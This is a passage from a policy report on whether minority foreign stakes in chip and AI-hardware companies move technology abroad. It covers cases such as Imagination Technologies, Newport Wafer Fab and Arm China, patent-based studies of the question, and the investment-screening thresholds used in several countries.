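| G42 in Cerebras, planned in 2024 | About 14% for $335 million | Yes, until September 2024 | G42's ties to China | Notice withdrawn March 2025; purchase lapsed in April |
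| G42 in Cerebras, 2026 | About 1% for $18,600 | None | None specific to this stake | Warrant exercised in January 2026 |
| Alpha Wave in Cerebras, 2026 | 6.4% | 20 per share after the listing | None specific to this stake | Still a shareholder before the listing |

These cases are a poor guide to how CFIUS usually treats small stakes in chip companies. The Rain case became public through a leak, and the Cerebras case because the company wanted to list its shares. A start-up that stays private, takes a foreign investor and passes review quickly has no reason to tell anyone. Cases that ran into trouble are therefore overrepresented, and a count of the known cases would make the committee look stricter than it is. The known cases also don't reveal how many investors gave up before filing, or how many took a seat at a chip company without telling the committee.

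The reasons are even less certain than the outcomes. There is no official explanation for the Rain case. For Cerebras, there is only the company's own summary of its commitments, written for investors and checked by its lawyers. The public record doesn't show whether CFIUS examined Alpha Wave's purchases and found no risk or never looked at them.

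## What do cases in Europe and Asia show?

British reviews are better documented than CFIUS reviews. Ministers publish a notice of each final order, and both MPs and an employment tribunal have examined one chip takeover in detail. The Chinese investor at the centre of the dispute over that takeover never directly owned a share in the company.

### How Chinese state money bought Imagination Technologies

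Imagination Technologies, a UK-based company, designs graphics processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. Graphics processors also run AI models, and only a handful of teams can design these processors well, according to evidence that Sir Hossein Yassaie, a former chief executive of Imagination, gave to MPs (Foreign Affairs Committee, *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK*, 2020).

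In 2017 Imagination lost Apple, its most important customer, and its share price collapsed. That autumn Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm then based in California, bought the whole company for £550 million, according to the BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology*. Earlier in the autumn, President Trump had blocked Canyon Bridge's bid for all of Lattice, an American chip designer.

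The fund that bought Imagination had one general partner and one limited partner, a Hong Kong company called Yitai Capital. Imagination later told MPs by letter who was behind Yitai.

| Owned entity | Owner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Canyon Bridge fund | Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, the general partner | 1% |
| The Canyon Bridge fund | Yitai Capital, the limited partner | 99% |
| Yitai Capital | China Venture Capital Fund Corporation | 100% |
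| China Venture Capital Fund Corporation | China Reform | 35.29% |
| China Venture Capital Fund Corporation | China Pacific Insurance, CCB Capital Management, CCB Trust and Shenzhen Investment Holding | 64.71% |

Ray Bingham, a founder of Canyon Bridge who was then Imagination's acting chief executive, had told MPs that China Reform, a state investment company, supplied 99% of the fund's money. The letter corrected this to 35%. The correction changes little about the Chinese state's overall part in the fund, because the other owners include two subsidiaries of a state-owned bank and the Shenzhen city government's investment company.

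Bingham insisted that limited partners had no say in how Imagination was run. He and two other partners owned Canyon Bridge, and the same three people made up Imagination's board. The American filing rule for state-backed investors counts only a government's interest in the general partner, so under that rule the Chinese state's interest in this fund would have been zero. In 2017, Canyon Bridge also promised the British government that it would keep Imagination's headquarters and workforce in the UK and lead the technology from there. Ron Black, who became chief executive at the start of 2019, told the BBC that Canyon Bridge had assured him "unequivocally" that China Reform would be passive.

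### Four new directors

In autumn 2019 China Reform began telling Canyon Bridge that it could do more for Imagination in China if it were closer to the board. It suggested four new directors, three from China Reform and an Australian from outside the group. Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that "the initiative was certainly theirs". The four would have outnumbered the three Canyon Bridge partners.

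Black says representatives of China Reform had already met him in Beijing in 2019, without anyone from Canyon Bridge. He says they asked him to work directly for them, move the British engineers' knowledge to Chinese engineers and then lay off the British ones, and that he refused. China Reform did not comment when the BBC asked about this.

In early April 2020 Black and several other executives resigned over the planned appointments. John Rayfield, the chief technical officer, gave MPs a commercial reason. He thought Imagination would find it very difficult to sell designs in the United States with those directors on the board, and could not succeed without that market. The culture secretary's office intervened, and China Reform agreed to withdraw its candidates. The committee's chair said this happened about 24 hours before the board was due to meet, but Bingham would not confirm the timing.

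Bingham took the withdrawal as proof that Canyon Bridge's partners were "fully in charge", but it is weak proof because they had discussed the idea with China Reform for months and dropped it after executives walked out, newspapers reported the plan and a minister's office became involved. A quieter proposal might have gone through. Black had already approached MPs and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and says none of them acted.

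Black also offered MPs an explanation of why the partners listened, in the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). A private equity firm normally has many investors, so no single one has much hold over it, and owns many companies to spread the risk. Canyon Bridge had essentially one investor and one company. Black's rough estimate, based on the industry's usual 2% annual fee, was that the investor paid three partners about $20 million a year. He said it would "turn off the management fees" when it wanted something changed. The estimate looks a little high for a £550 million purchase, and the claim about withheld fees is Black's own. But the fund's structure is on record, and a manager with a single paying client has an obvious reason to keep that client happy.

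### What the employment tribunal found

Black withdrew his resignation, and Bingham agreed to let him stay. The board dismissed him anyway on 10 April 2020, and he took the company and its three directors to an employment tribunal. The panel concluded that the directors' main reason for dismissing Black was his whistleblowing (Employment Tribunals, *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others Reasons*, 2026). He had raised concerns about a move to China and about Peter Kuo, a Canyon Bridge partner, according to Flaherty's *Imagination CEO to retire, China tribunal reports*.

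The panel also concluded that Bingham, who had wanted to keep Black, joined the other two directors partly to preserve unity on the board and partly because of "pressure from China Reform". When MPs asked Bingham a month after the dismissal whether China Reform had expressed any view on the choice of chief executive, he replied "not as yet". The tribunal's finding is the best evidence in the case that a limited partner with no formal say influenced an important decision, because the panel heard the evidence and had no reason to exaggerate the investor's role.

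Still, the panel was judging a dismissal, not a threat to national security. It held Black 20% to blame because he had coordinated the executives' resignations and brought the company bad publicity. It thought he would have left within six months anyway. He had claimed losses of $257 million and received $1,997,257, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited others 3307544.2020 Remedy Judgment* (2026).

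The panel noted that Imagination's board worked informally and kept no minutes of the meetings in question, so a regulator searching the company's papers for the investor's influence would have found little. In May 2026 the tribunal refused for a second time to give the case documents to UK-China Transparency, a British research group. The judge held that the group wanted them for its research on the Chinese government, not to understand the ruling, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited Others 3307544.2020 Reconsideration Judgment* (2026).

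### Licences to Chinese AI chip firms

The most serious allegation came from UK-China Transparency, which accused Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge of helping to transfer key graphics technology to Chinese companies that now compete with Imagination. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology* lists three recipients, Moore Threads, Biren and InnoSilicon, and reports that all three could be using an instruction set (the basic commands a processor understands) that Imagination developed. Moore Threads and Biren design AI chips, and the US government blacklisted both in October 2023.

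Two whistleblowers claimed that the licences were so comprehensive that they transferred critical AI technology. Imagination denied this, according to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*. Imagination told the BBC that it had always complied with export and trade laws and that its technology is not used in military products. The BBC nevertheless reports as fact that Imagination's technology went to China after Black left.

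Both accounts could be largely true. Imagination makes its money from licensing, and every licence transfers some technology. In 2020 Bingham told MPs that, with one small exception, none of its licences had needed export clearance, because the designs went into consumer products. The dispute is about how far the company went beyond an ordinary licence, under which a customer receives a finished block, its documentation and help with fitting it into a chip. Teaching the customer's engineers to design the next block themselves would go beyond that, and it would match what Black says China Reform asked him for.

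Imagination had commercial reasons to expand in China regardless of who owned it. It had lost half its revenue when Apple left, and Bingham said that Black himself had begun building up the company's Chinese engineering and customer support. If it had been independent and short of cash, Imagination might have sold similar licences to the same firms.

It is also hard to say how much the recipients gained. Biren designed its best-known accelerator for TSMC's factories and lost access to them when the United States tightened its export rules in 2022. But whatever its engineers learned about designing graphics chips remains useful no matter which factory makes them.

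### Imagination in 2026

Canyon Bridge still owns Imagination, which is struggling. Ingham (2026) reports in *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future* that revenue fell 39.7% in 2025 to $65.1 million, mainly because a long-term customer, thought to be Apple, had left. About 18% of revenue comes from China and 31% from the United States, so Imagination does not sell mainly to China, even though its owner is Chinese-funded.

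Imagination had too little cash to meet the terms of a $100 million convertible loan from Fortress, an American investment firm, according to its accounts. Canyon Bridge, Imagination's owner, has put in $37 million this year, more than half of what the company earned from customers in 2025. This funding gives Canyon Bridge's backers leverage over Imagination's managers, and Fortress has leverage too.

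Imagination says trading has since improved and it has signed a long-term deal in consumer devices. Canyon Bridge tried to sell the company but gave up, citing poor market conditions. Harold, in *A new CEO, a cleared deck*, thinks Canyon Bridge's Chinese limited partner helps explain why nobody has bought the company, since any American or European buyer would expect a regulatory review. The supposedly passive investor has therefore reduced the company's options, even if it asks for nothing more.

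### Newport Wafer Fab: from 14% to all of it

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech of China, started as a minority shareholder in Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales. It held about 14% until 5 July 2021, when it acquired the other 86%, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022).

Nexperia's 14% stake could not by itself have given it the factory, but Nexperia was also a major customer and creditor. According to accounts at the time, the factory ran short of money and fell behind on its obligations to Nexperia. That put Nexperia in a far stronger position than an outside bidder, who would have had to negotiate with both the owners and Nexperia. A reviewer would have had to look beyond the small shareholding, to the supply contract and the debt, to see that Nexperia was likely to end up with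 the company if it got into trouble.

In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. The South China Morning Post reported that this was the first time ministers had used their new powers to undo a deal that closed before those powers took effect. The order concerned the purchase of the 86%, so in principle Nexperia could have kept its original 14% stake.

Ministers named two risks, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Nexperia might restart work on compound semiconductors, which use materials other than plain silicon, and the know-how from that work could undermine British capabilities. The factory might also give Nexperia access to expertise in the neighbouring cluster of chip companies. Both risks concerned what the factory could lead to more than the simple power components it was making. Neither had much to do with AI, so the case is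 relevant here because of how the stake grew.

Nexperia (2022) protested that two earlier security reviews had cleared its purchase of the site. It had a point about consistency, and the delay hurt everyone involved. The order came sixteen months after the purchase, and Vishay did not finish buying the site until March 2024. Ministers made a final order on that deal too, although Vishay is an American company (Cabinet Office, 2024).

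Later events made the government's caution look more reasonable. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute told the Business and Trade Committee that the Dutch government has accused Wingtech of transferring technology from Nexperia's site in Manchester. But that accusation is against an owner with full control, and it doesn't show what Nexperia learned in Newport as a 14% shareholder.

### Unigroup's three offers in Taiwan

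Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip group majority-owned by Tsinghua University, sought minority stakes on a larger scale. In late 2015 it agreed to buy about a quarter of each of three Taiwanese firms that package and test chips: Powertech, Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) and ChipMOS. It offered roughly $2.7 billion in all. The following year it also took a small stake in Lattice, before Canyon Bridge bid for the whole company.

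None of the three stakes would have given Unigroup control, and an official looking at any one alone might have seen a financial investor bringing new money. Together they would have made one Chinese group a leading shareholder in three competing suppliers. It could have compared their prices, seen which customers were booking capacity at each, and judged which was weakest. It could also have discouraged them from competing with one another or with Chinese packaging firms. The US Congress later recognised this problem in FIRRMA, suggesting that CFIUS consider the pattern of a foreign investor's recent deals in one type of technology.

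The three agreements failed for different reasons. SPIL's managers had wanted Unigroup's investment partly as a defence against ASE, a larger Taiwanese rival that had already bought about 25% of SPIL against their wishes. Unigroup would have bought new shares, reducing ASE's holding to about 19%. SPIL abandoned the plan in spring 2016 and soon agreed to combine with ASE instead. ChipMOS ended its agreement in November 2016, and Powertech's lapsed in January 2017 without the approval it needed from Taiwanese regulators.

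Politics also played a part. Chinese investment in the chip industry became an issue in Taiwan's January 2016 election, and the party that won was much more wary of it than its predecessor. Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, had hurt his case by also talking publicly about investing in Taiwanese chip design, which the law then barred Chinese investors from doing. Regulators were therefore not the only reason the deals failed. One failed because of a rival's bid, and the other two failed while a new government showed little interest in approving them.

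Two later developments make the failed stakes look more important than they did at the time. SPIL, now part of ASE, packages AI chips for Nvidia, so Unigroup could by now have been a large shareholder in a supplier that AI accelerators depend on. Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and a consortium led by two Chinese investment firms took it over in 2022. If the Taiwanese deals had closed, that takeover would have given the three stakes new ultimate owners without any sale of shares in the Taiwanese companies.

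### Arm China: the votes were not enough

At Arm China, the foreign minority shareholder owned the technology. In 2018 Arm sold 51% of its Chinese subsidiary for $775 million to investors led by Hopu, a Chinese private equity firm, and kept the other 49%. The new joint venture received the right to license Arm's designs to customers in China.

In June 2020 Arm China's board voted seven to one to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. Arm and Hopu accused him of conflicts of interest, including an investment fund he had set up on the side. Wu rejected the decision and stayed. He was the company's registered legal representative, with authority to sign on its behalf, and he held the company seal, which Chinese businesses stamp on documents to make them binding. The authorities would normally expect papers bearing that seal before registering a new representative. Wu also controlled the offices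 and kept the support of some of the staff.

Nearly two years passed before officials in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative, in April 2022, and Arm could announce Wu's replacement. By the usual measures, Arm had enough voting power to replace Wu easily, but it lacked the practical means to carry out the decision and depended on local officials to supply them. Arm held almost half of the shares, Hopu, the lead investor on the other side, agreed with it, and the vote was never close.

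The same would apply to a foreign state's fund with 49% of an American or British chip company. The fund might win a vote, but the staff, courts and police would be in the host country, whose government could overrule it. A host government that wants to weaken a foreign shareholder can limit its ability to steer the company far more than its access to information.

### What moved through shares and what moved through contracts

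Arm's main leverage over its Chinese joint venture, Arm China, was its ownership of the chip designs. Arm China needed new designs to keep its customers, and Arm decided which ones to supply, within limits set by governments. In 2022, Arm concluded that British and American export controls would prevent it from licensing its fastest server processor cores to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Its stake in Arm China did not affect those controls. Before its 2023 stock market listing, Arm transferred the stake to a company controlled by its parent, SoftBank, and kept only a small indirect interest. It continued to earn licence fees and royalties through the joint venture.

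When the agreement for Unigroup to buy shares in Taiwan's ChipMOS ended, Unigroup instead agreed to buy 48% of ChipMOS's Shanghai subsidiary, and other investors in the same group agreed to buy about 7% more. A packaging firm probably transfers more practical knowledge by sending engineers and equipment to a joint venture in China than by accepting a Chinese shareholder at home, because the partner's staff work alongside its engineers.

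Nexperia might have taken over the Newport factory when the factory ran out of money even if it had owned no shares, because its pressure on the factory came from being a creditor and a customer with a supply contract. Its 14% stake probably made the takeover easier by giving it an earlier view of the factory's finances and a reason to care who owned the rest.

Imagination is the case where the effect of ownership is hardest to separate from the effect of the contracts. Any technology that reached Biren and Moore Threads went through licences that an independent Imagination could also have lawfully signed. Ownership would matter if it made the company sign deals that an ordinary owner would have refused. The licence terms, which are not public, would be the best test, because a profit-seeking licensor would charge a great deal to train a future competitor, or would decline. Low fees for comprehensive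 licences and training would be hard to explain without the investor's influence, whereas high fees would suggest that the company signed because it needed money.

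## Is there evidence that minority investment moves technology abroad?

In a case like Imagination's, nobody can know what the company would have done under a different owner. Economists have tried instead to compare hundreds of investments and look for evidence of learning in patents. Their results suggest that countries learn from the foreign start-ups their companies fund. But the studies cover many industries, not chips in particular, and patents can't show whether the learning did any harm.

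### Patents before and after an investment

*Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) studies corporate venture capital, which is investment by established companies in start-ups. It identifies 344 companies from 32 foreign countries that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. These companies backed 3,560 start-ups, about half of which held patents. The data show whether and how much a country's companies invested in a field, but not whether they got a board seat.

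The measure of learning is based on US patents, each of which belongs to a technology class and cites earlier related patents. If a Japanese company invests in an American sensor start-up and Japanese patents then cite more sensor patents, knowledge may have moved to Japan.

Japanese sensor patents might have increased anyway, so the economists needed a comparison. They matched each country's first investment in a class with another class in which that country never invested. The two classes had similar numbers of applications and citations from that country over the previous five years. If applications rose from 20 to 26 a year in the first class and from 20 to 22 in the other, the estimated effect of the investment would be four applications a year, or six minus two.

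After an investment, patent applications from the investor's country rose by about 17% relative to the comparison class, and citations rose by about 31%. With other definitions of the classes, the increases ranged from 12% to 20% for applications and from 25% to 38% for citations. For a country that files ten applications a year in a class, a 17% increase would mean about two more a year.

The investing companies also became more likely to cite the patents of start-ups they had funded. In years when a start-up held patents, the chance that its investor cited one rose from about 4% to nearly 8%.

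Applications increased more with Chinese investments, by 49% compared with 19% for the whole sample. (The 19% is the exact equivalent of the 17% above, which is in logarithms.) The Chinese sample is small, though, and most of its deals are recent. Effects were also larger in classes that draw heavily on academic research. A later summary, *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024), reported larger effects in classes containing patents under a secrecy order, which the US government uses to stop the publication of sensitive inventions.

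### Why the investors' own plans could explain the results

The main reason to doubt that the investments caused the increase is that investors choose where to invest. A Korean electronics group that decides to make a new kind of sensor might, in a single year, hire fifty engineers, open a laboratory and buy 6% of a Californian start-up in the field. Its patent applications would increase whether or not it learned anything from the start-up.

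The economists tested several versions of this objection. If companies had been moving into a field gradually, their country's applications should have pulled ahead of the comparison class before the investment, but they did not. If a breakthrough had drawn everyone into the field, applications should also have risen in similar countries that did not invest, but using those countries as the comparison gave much the same result. Adjusting for each country's other direct investment in the United States changed almost nothing.

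These tests don't rule out the Korean example, because the group's plan began in the year it bought the shares. Countries also invested more in classes where they trailed the United States. That could reflect a wish to learn from start-ups, or a national effort to catch up that includes plenty of other research spending. Akcigit and colleagues describe the results as correlations.

Some of the extra citations may show only that the investor knew about the start-up's public patents. A company that examined a start-up before investing probably knows its patents, and US rules require patent applicants to disclose relevant earlier patents they know about.

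### What changed after FIRRMA

A change in the law that reduces investment can give researchers a better test, because the reduction is unrelated to any one investor's plans. The economist Fiona Paine used the 2018 FIRRMA pilot programme as such a test. The programme made filing with CFIUS compulsory for certain deals in 27 industries, including semiconductor manufacturing and biotechnology. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) summarises her finding that Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer American start-ups in the affected industries, relative to other industries.

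To find out whether less knowledge flowed as well, Paine compared American and Chinese biotechnology start-ups that were working on similar therapies and shared a Chinese investor. Before FIRRMA, progress at the American start-ups was correlated with progress at the Chinese ones. Afterwards the correlation weakened, and the Chinese start-ups fell further behind.

This is the most direct evidence that screening reduced the flow of knowledge, but other explanations are possible. An investor that believes in a therapy may back start-ups developing it in both countries, and those start-ups could progress together without learning from each other. Relations between the United States and China also worsened in those years for reasons unrelated to FIRRMA. Paine and colleagues accept that their research cannot prove that the law prevented a transfer harmful to national security. The test would also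 be hard to repeat for chips, because a chip start-up's progress is mostly private, whereas outsiders can follow a drug through clinical trials.

A third approach studies what happens after two countries sign a treaty to protect each other's investors. Bian, Meier and Xu, whose work Paine and colleagues also review, found that the investing country then patented more of its partner's inventions at home and cited its partner's patents more often. Governments sign these treaties for many reasons, so an individual company's plans are less likely to explain the result. But the treaties also encourage takeovers and joint ventures, so the study can't isolate the effect of minority stakes.

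### Why harmless and harmful learning look alike

Knowledge also appears to flow to the United States when American venture firms invest abroad. Qiu, in *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers*, studied foreign start-ups that received their first investment from a US venture firm between 2000 and 2017. She looked only at patents the start-ups already had, because the new investor could not have influenced them. After the investment, the yearly chance that an American patent would cite one of them rose by 3.5 percentage points, from about 19%. Citations from third countries did not change, which makes it less likely that the increase came from venture firms picking better start-ups.

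The increase was concentrated among American companies whose investors had previously invested alongside the venture firm. Companies that were merely in the same city as the firm showed no increase. The venture firms in the study were financial investors with no products of their own, so an investor can apparently spread knowledge without being able to use it. For a security reviewer, a fund's regular co-investors may therefore matter as much as the fund itself.

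In one of Qiu's examples, the American firm Alta Partners invested in the Swedish drug company Biovitrum in 2005. Three years later, Array BioPharma, an American company linked to Alta through earlier deals, became the first in the United States to cite a Biovitrum patent on a method for joining chemical rings. Few people would call this a security loss, but the citation would look the same if the patent had covered a chip's memory controller and a state fund had passed the idea to a military supplier.

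Ordinary reading also moves ideas across borders. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) cites earlier work showing that basic internet adoption increased patent citations between distant places. A citation identifies two inventions and their owners, but does not show whether the second inventor read the published patent, hired someone from the start-up or received confidential documents.

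Patents are also likely to miss the most serious losses. A military laboratory would have good reason not to patent a copied chip design, and an intelligence agency that learned of a hardware flaw would have nothing to patent. Much of what patents do record is harmless. About two thirds of the foreign corporate money that Akcigit and colleagues studied came from Japan, Germany, Switzerland, France, the United Kingdom and Singapore, none of which is a strategic rival of the United States.

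The economists therefore needed an outside figure for the dangers of foreign investment to weigh against its benefits, and they used the cost of American nuclear weapons after the Second World War. If that cost is set at 1.6% of GDP, the approximate cost of developing and deploying the weapons, the best policy in their model is to lower barriers to foreign corporate investors by 52%. If it is set at 2.3%, which includes maintenance and other costs, the best policy is to raise them. The patent results can't show which figure better fits a stake in a chip company.

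### What the Defense Department study documents

*China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), written for the Defense Department's innovation unit, is the best-known official study of Chinese venture investment. It influenced the debate that led to FIRRMA. Brown and Singh mostly document investment and China's stated ambitions, and infer technology transfer from the two.

Chinese investors took part in 1,201 American venture financings between January 2010 and October 2017. In 2015, the peak year, they joined 271 deals worth $11.5 billion, or 16% of the value of all US venture deals. The $11.5 billion includes money from every investor in those deals, and the Chinese investors contributed roughly $3 billion to $4 billion of it. The study names artificial intelligence, robotics, virtual reality and financial technology as areas of Chinese interest, but has no separate count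 for chip start-ups.

There is also substantial evidence of Chinese aims. The government published plans to acquire foreign technology and build up its chip industry, and individual investors may be open about their aims too. According to BioCentury's *Chinese foothold in U.S. biotech is growing, USTR report finds*, the US Trade Representative wrote that the venture firm 6 Dimensions "makes no secret" of wanting access to American technology through its investments. But an investor that wants technology may not get it, or may get it lawfully through a partnership that the start-up also wants.

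There are few actual cases. Brown and Singh describe Quixey, a Silicon Valley start-up that made software for searching within apps. Alibaba was both a large investor and one of its most important customers. Alibaba refused to pay for custom work, then used Quixey's shortage of cash to negotiate favourable financing terms. This put Alibaba in a better position to bid for the company or its technology later, but Brown and Singh do not report that it obtained the technology improperly. They concede that there are too few examples to show that Chinese investors follow a standard strategy.

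Kateeva, founded by scientists trained at MIT, was closer to the chip industry. It made printers for manufacturing the organic light-emitting displays used in phones and televisions. According to Paine and colleagues, it raised $88 million in 2016 in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL, after American venture firms had become reluctant to keep funding it. A convertible loan from a Chinese finance group in 2019 strengthened the Chinese investors' position. The founders and senior engineers began to leave, and important manufacturing work and intellectual property appeared to move to China. The technology seems to have moved mainly after the Chinese investors gained more control, so the case is better evidence that a stake can grow than that technology leaks through a small one.

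### Other ways chip know-how travels

A state that wants chip technology can get it in several ways, and minority investment is one of the less thoroughly documented.

| Route | What it moves best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting or paying engineers | Detailed know-how, including what failed | Tokyo Electron's fine in the TSMC trade-secrets case |
| Licences and joint ventures | Working designs, documents and training | Imagination's licences to Chinese chip designers; Arm China |
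| Customer relations | Interface specifications and test results | Close engineering ties at Cerebras, but no proven leak |
| Cyber theft | Files, including source code | Thefts from Google and Adobe; US indictments of Chinese military hackers |
| Smuggled chips | Finished hardware | Reported use by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek |
| Minority stakes | Plans and the reasons behind designs | Patent correlations across many industries |

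Engineers are probably the most valuable source of know-how, because they can explain a design and adapt it to a different factory. Brown and Singh report the FBI's view, which is not specific to chips, that China pays its nationals to seek jobs at American companies whose technology it wants. Recruiting someone openly is often legal, and the new employer gains years of experience that board papers can't convey. Paine and colleagues argue that restricting foreign capital will achieve little if skilled people can freely take the same knowledge abroad.

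Of the lawful channels, licences and joint ventures move the most technology, since a licensee gets a working design and a shareholder normally doesn't. Hackers can also steal whole files. Brown and Singh list the theft of source code from Google and Adobe, and a Chinese military unit that broke into more than 141 companies in 20 industries. The thief still has to work out why the engineers made their choices, and a recruited engineer or an investor who shares inside knowledge could help with that.

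Smuggling, by contrast, brings in computing power but not the knowledge of how to design chips. Paine and colleagues write that DeepSeek relied partly on smuggled chips, along with legal imports and stockpiles built up before the rules changed. For a country that wants to train AI models soon, a shipment of accelerators is more useful than an observer seat at a start-up that may never finish its chip.

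The documented losses in chips and related software came mostly through engineers, licences and hacking, but that ranking is uncertain because the cases are a small and uneven sample. The widely quoted estimate of $300 billion a year in stolen intellectual property, which Brown and Singh repeat, covers every industry, so it can't be used to work out how much chip know-how was lost by each route.

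### What the lack of a proven chip case means

None of these studies identifies a minority investor that passed a chip company's technology to a foreign state. The closest chip case is Imagination, but its Chinese-funded owner held the whole company.

A real case might stay hidden. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, and a start-up that suspects its investor may not want its customers to know. FDD (2022), a Washington think tank, found private investment so opaque that it is hard to reach firm conclusions even about how much foreign money is involved. If a board observer repeats information in private, there is no stolen file for a prosecutor to find, so court records show more about theft than about what investors learn. Akcigit and colleagues refer to classified reports on harmful investments, so officials may know of cases that the public does not.

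But Brown and Singh were writing to persuade the government to widen its powers, and a clear example involving chips would have helped them. They offered Quixey instead, which suggests that clear examples were rare, at least among those they could publish.

The lack of a public case is stronger evidence against transfers the more often they become public. Suppose that one in twenty transfers became public, each independently of the others. If twenty had taken place, there would be a 36% chance that none was known. With sixty, the chance would be about 5%. The lack of a public case is therefore fairly good evidence against transfers on a large scale but weak evidence against a handful, and even a few could matter if one involved a widely licensed design.

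Some cases may also be on record as disputes over employees taking trade secrets. An investor who attends board meetings learns which engineers solved the hardest problems, and a state-backed rival could then offer those engineers jobs. If the start-up sued, the court papers might not mention the investor.

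## Where do other rules draw the line?

No study shows how large a stake has to be before it becomes dangerous, but investors need a rule they can apply before they buy. American reviewers look mainly at the rights that come with a stake. Most other governments start with the size of the stake, and their thresholds for chip companies range from 1% in Japan to more than 25% in Britain.

| Country | Main rule | Stake in a chip company that needs notice or approval |
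|---|---|---|
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, as amended in 2020 | 1% of a listed company, any share of an unlisted one, with exemptions |
| Netherlands | Vifo Act, in force since June 2023 | 10% of the votes, or the right to appoint a director |
| Taiwan (mainland Chinese investors) | Investment measures of 2009, as amended in December 2020 | 10% of a listed company, any share of an unlisted one |
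| Germany | Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, as amended in May 2021 | 20% of the votes |
| United Kingdom | National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022 | More than 25% of the shares or votes |
| Canada | Investment Canada Act, as amended in March 2024 | Control, plus some minority stakes once regulations name the sectors |
| China | Security review measures, in force since January 2021 | Actual control, which can exist below 50% |

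### Britain: a high threshold with discretion below it

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act, a buyer must notify ministers and wait for approval when its shares or votes in a company in a sensitive sector rise above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026) lists another trigger, the right to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution. Because the Act counts shares as well as votes, a buyer would need approval for a 26% stake even if its shares carried no votes.

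Ministers can call in a smaller purchase, in any industry, if it gives the buyer "material influence" over the company's policy. The term comes from merger law. The competition authority may examine any holding of 15% or more, and sometimes smaller ones, and it considers board seats and commercial agreements as well as votes. In May 2022 ministers called in a purchase that had raised the telecoms investor Altice's stake in BT from 12.1% to 18%, and they cleared it three months later.

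Material influence does not cover an investor who learns a great deal about a company without affecting its decisions. The Act partly fills this gap by also letting ministers review transfers of assets, including designs and know-how. The first deal they blocked under the Act, in July 2022, involved no shares. It was a licence that would have let a Beijing company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

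The British scheme applies to domestic buyers as well as foreign ones, which helps explain why ministers reviewed 1,220 notifications in 2025–26, more than three times the CFIUS total for 2025. They called in 4.4% of them. Acquirers associated with the UK were involved in 52% of the call-ins and Chinese ones in 30%, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

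In March 2026 UK ministers decided to change the list of sensitive sectors but not the percentages, as they explained in their consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Semiconductors will get their own schedule, which will cover more of the design process and advanced packaging. Some respondents wanted to leave out mature chip technology, but ministers kept the schedule broad because chips have both civil and military uses and other critical technologies depend on them. They narrowed the AI schedule to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, so businesses that only use AI will rarely have to notify. The changes still needed secondary legislation in late September 2026.

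### Germany and the Netherlands

In Germany, an investor from outside the EU must notify the economics ministry when it buys 10% of the votes in a defence company or an operator of critical infrastructure. The threshold is 20% for a list of technologies that includes integrated circuits and certain AI systems. The ministry had proposed 10% for these technologies too, but raised the figure after industry objected. In other industries, the ministry can review purchases of 25% or more, but the investor does not have to notify it.

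Germany may also review a smaller stake if it comes with extra board seats, vetoes over strategic decisions or rights to sensitive information that together give the investor influence comparable to that of a stake at the threshold. The investor does not have to notify the ministry in such a case, so the ministry has to find out about the deal itself.

The Chinese shipping company COSCO wanted 35% of a container terminal in Hamburg. In October 2022 the German government limited it to less than 25%, the threshold that then applied to the terminal, and barred it from gaining extra influence by contract. COSCO then took a 24.99% stake.

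Dutch rules come closer to the American ones. For highly sensitive technologies, which include semiconductor technology, an investor must notify the government when it reaches 10%, 20% or 25% of the votes, or when an agreement lets it appoint or dismiss even one director, so a 2% holder with that right must notify. In 2025 the Dutch government proposed extending the law to AI.

### Japan: 1%, with conditions

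Until 2020 a foreigner could buy up to 10% of a sensitive Japanese listed company without telling the government in advance. The Diet, Japan's parliament, cut that to 1%. Many portfolio investors hold 1% of large Japanese companies, so the law also created exemptions, which largely determine which investors must notify the government before buying.

To be exempt from Japan's prior-notification requirement, a foreign investor must promise not to put itself or a closely related person on the board, not to propose that the company sell or close its sensitive business, and not to seek non-public technical information about that business. In "core" sectors, which include much of the chip industry, an ordinary investor must also stay below 10%, keep off committees that make decisions about the core business, and avoid sending the board written proposals that require a response by a deadline. Supervised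 foreign financial institutions can exceed 10% if they keep the three basic promises. State-owned investors can use the exemptions only if the finance ministry has accredited them. No exemption covers unlisted companies in core sectors, so a foreign investor must notify the government before buying any shares in a private Japanese chip start-up.

Checking whether investors keep their promises can be difficult. In March 2021 a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Tencent used the exemption to buy 3.65% of Rakuten, a Japanese internet and mobile phone company, without prior notice. Tencent described the purchase as a purely financial investment. Japanese officials then had to monitor whether it kept its promises.

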